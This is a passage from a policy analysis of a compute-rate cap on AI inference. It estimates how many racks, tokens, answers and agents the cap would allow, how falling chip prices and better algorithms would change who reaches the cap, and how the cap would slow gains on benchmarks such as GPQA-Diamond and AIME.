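If the rule rated chips by their speed on 16-bit numbers instead of four-bit numbers, each rack would count for a quarter as much, and the cap would allow about 556 racks and 220 million output tokens a second. With four-bit ratings, the cap allows 139 racks, which would produce about 36 million tokens a second with eight-bit weights and 56 million with four-bit weights. That gain is about 1.5x rather than 2x because attention runs on eight-bit numbers in both cases.

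Shortening answers saves less time when prompts are long. Cutting each answer from 1,000 tokens to 500 would save only about a sixth of the arithmetic time, because most of that time goes to reading the 8,000-token prompt. The 139 racks could then give about 67,000 answers a second instead of 56,000. For a reasoning model answering a short question at length, halving the answer would save close to half the time.

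### Cheaper chips and the number of operators at the cap

Cheaper chips still matter to a regulator, because they let more operators reach the cap. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, give a simple model of who gains from lower costs. They wrote it for training, but the same steps apply to inference:

**performance = f_a(f_h(investment))**

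The function f_h turns dollars into operations and improves as chips get cheaper. The function f_a turns operations into performance and improves as algorithms do. Either improvement lowers the cost of a given level of performance, so more people can afford it (the access effect), and raises the performance that a given budget buys (the performance effect).

Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photographs, cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. By then a hobbyist could afford training that had once required a research budget, and a company that still spent $1,000 could train a better classifier.

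A compute-rate cap limits how many operations an operator can run in a given time. An operator at the cap can't turn cheaper chips into more operations, so only better algorithms improve its systems. Operators below the cap gain from both until they reach it.

In the model of Pilz and colleagues, large investors normally keep their lead because the improvement that lets others copy their last system also lets the investors build a better one. The exception is a task with a performance ceiling, such as reading handwritten digits, where classifiers passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s and others could catch up. A cap would similarly help others catch up, although performance at the cap would keep rising as algorithms improved. Large companies could still stay ahead by keeping their best algorithms secret.

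Catching up would also shorten the time when only a few companies have a new and dangerous capability. Pilz and colleagues see that interval as the chance to warn others and build defences. A regulator would have more operators to watch at the cap, and the others would follow the first one sooner.

How fast a cluster at the cap becomes cheaper depends mostly on the price of chips. By Aguirre's conversion, such a cluster costs about $500 million in B200s. If performance per dollar rises 30% a year, the same cluster would cost about $230 million after three years, and at 49% a year about $150 million. Those falls of 2.2x and 3.3x are much smaller than the 150x or 1,590x of the token price trends. Token prices have little effect on the cost of the cluster, and the cap doesn't apply to customers who buy tokens because they don't run it. Lower token prices could still bring a host closer to the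 cap if they attract more customers to a service that counts as a single system under the rule.

The objection is strongest for the cost of a particular capability, which falls much faster than the cost of a cluster at the cap. Suppose some capability needs the full 10^20 FLOP/s today. If the operations it needs fall 33x in three years and chips become 2.2x cheaper, an operator could then have it for about $7 million, with 3 × 10^18 FLOP/s. That would be legal under a fixed cap but still above Aguirre's reporting threshold of 10^18 FLOP/s. If operations kept falling at the same pace, the capability would drop below the reporting threshold just under four years from today. An agency that lowered the cap to account for better algorithms would have to lower the reporting threshold too.

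### Tasks that need more operations

A fixed capability takes fewer operations each year, but the newest capabilities take more. In Gundlach and colleagues' data, the cost of running the record-holding model rose 3x to 18x a year. Chips became cheaper over the same period, so operations per task probably rose at least as fast as cost, unless markups on the best models grew.

At the low end of that range, a cap that allowed 56,000 record-level answers a second today would allow about 2,100 after three years. At the high end, it would allow about ten. The trends come from only five to seven record-holding models on each test, so the high end is not a forecast. Even at the low end, an operator that always wanted the best available answers would get fewer of them each year under the same cap.

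Long prompts also tighten the cap. Epoch AI's estimates for the world's chips imply that 139 racks would generate about 17 million tokens a second with prompts of 25,000 tokens, a typical length for coding agents, and 1.4 million with prompts of 128,000. With the longer prompts, the racks could run about 40,000 agents at 35 tokens a second each, compared with 1.6 million ordinary conversations. Caching would raise the number of agents.

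A single hard task can take a noticeable share of the cap. Gundlach and colleagues cite a cost of about $3,000 per task for OpenAI's o3, at its highest setting, on the ARC-AGI puzzle benchmark in 2024. At the cost of GB300 chip time worked out earlier, $3,000 would buy about 9 × 10^22 rated operations, or 15 minutes of work for a cluster at the cap. The real number of operations was probably lower, since 2024 chips did fewer operations per dollar and the price may have included a markup.

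A cap would therefore slow progress most on tasks where better scores have depended on more computation. The regressions by Gundlach and colleagues allow a rough estimate. Among price-performance leaders, they give the yearly rise in score with and without a fixed cost per run. A fixed number of operations is slightly stricter than a fixed cost, because cheaper chips let the same money buy more operations each year. The third row adjusts for that, with chips becoming 1.43x cheaper a year and the paper's logarithms taken as base 10:

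| Score after one year, starting from 50% | GPQA-Diamond | AIME |
|---|---|---|
| No limit on spending | 79% | 93% |
| Fixed cost per run | 66% | 90% |
| Fixed operations per run | 64% | 88% |

Holding operations fixed would cut the yearly gain by about half on GPQA-Diamond and make little difference on AIME. These estimates are based on correlations among past models, and operators would presumably look harder for efficient methods under a cap.

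A compute-rate cap limits operations per second, not operations per answer. A company serving millions of customers would have to choose between better answers and more of them. An operator with only a few problems could use its whole allowance on each in turn, and the cap would mainly make it wait longer.
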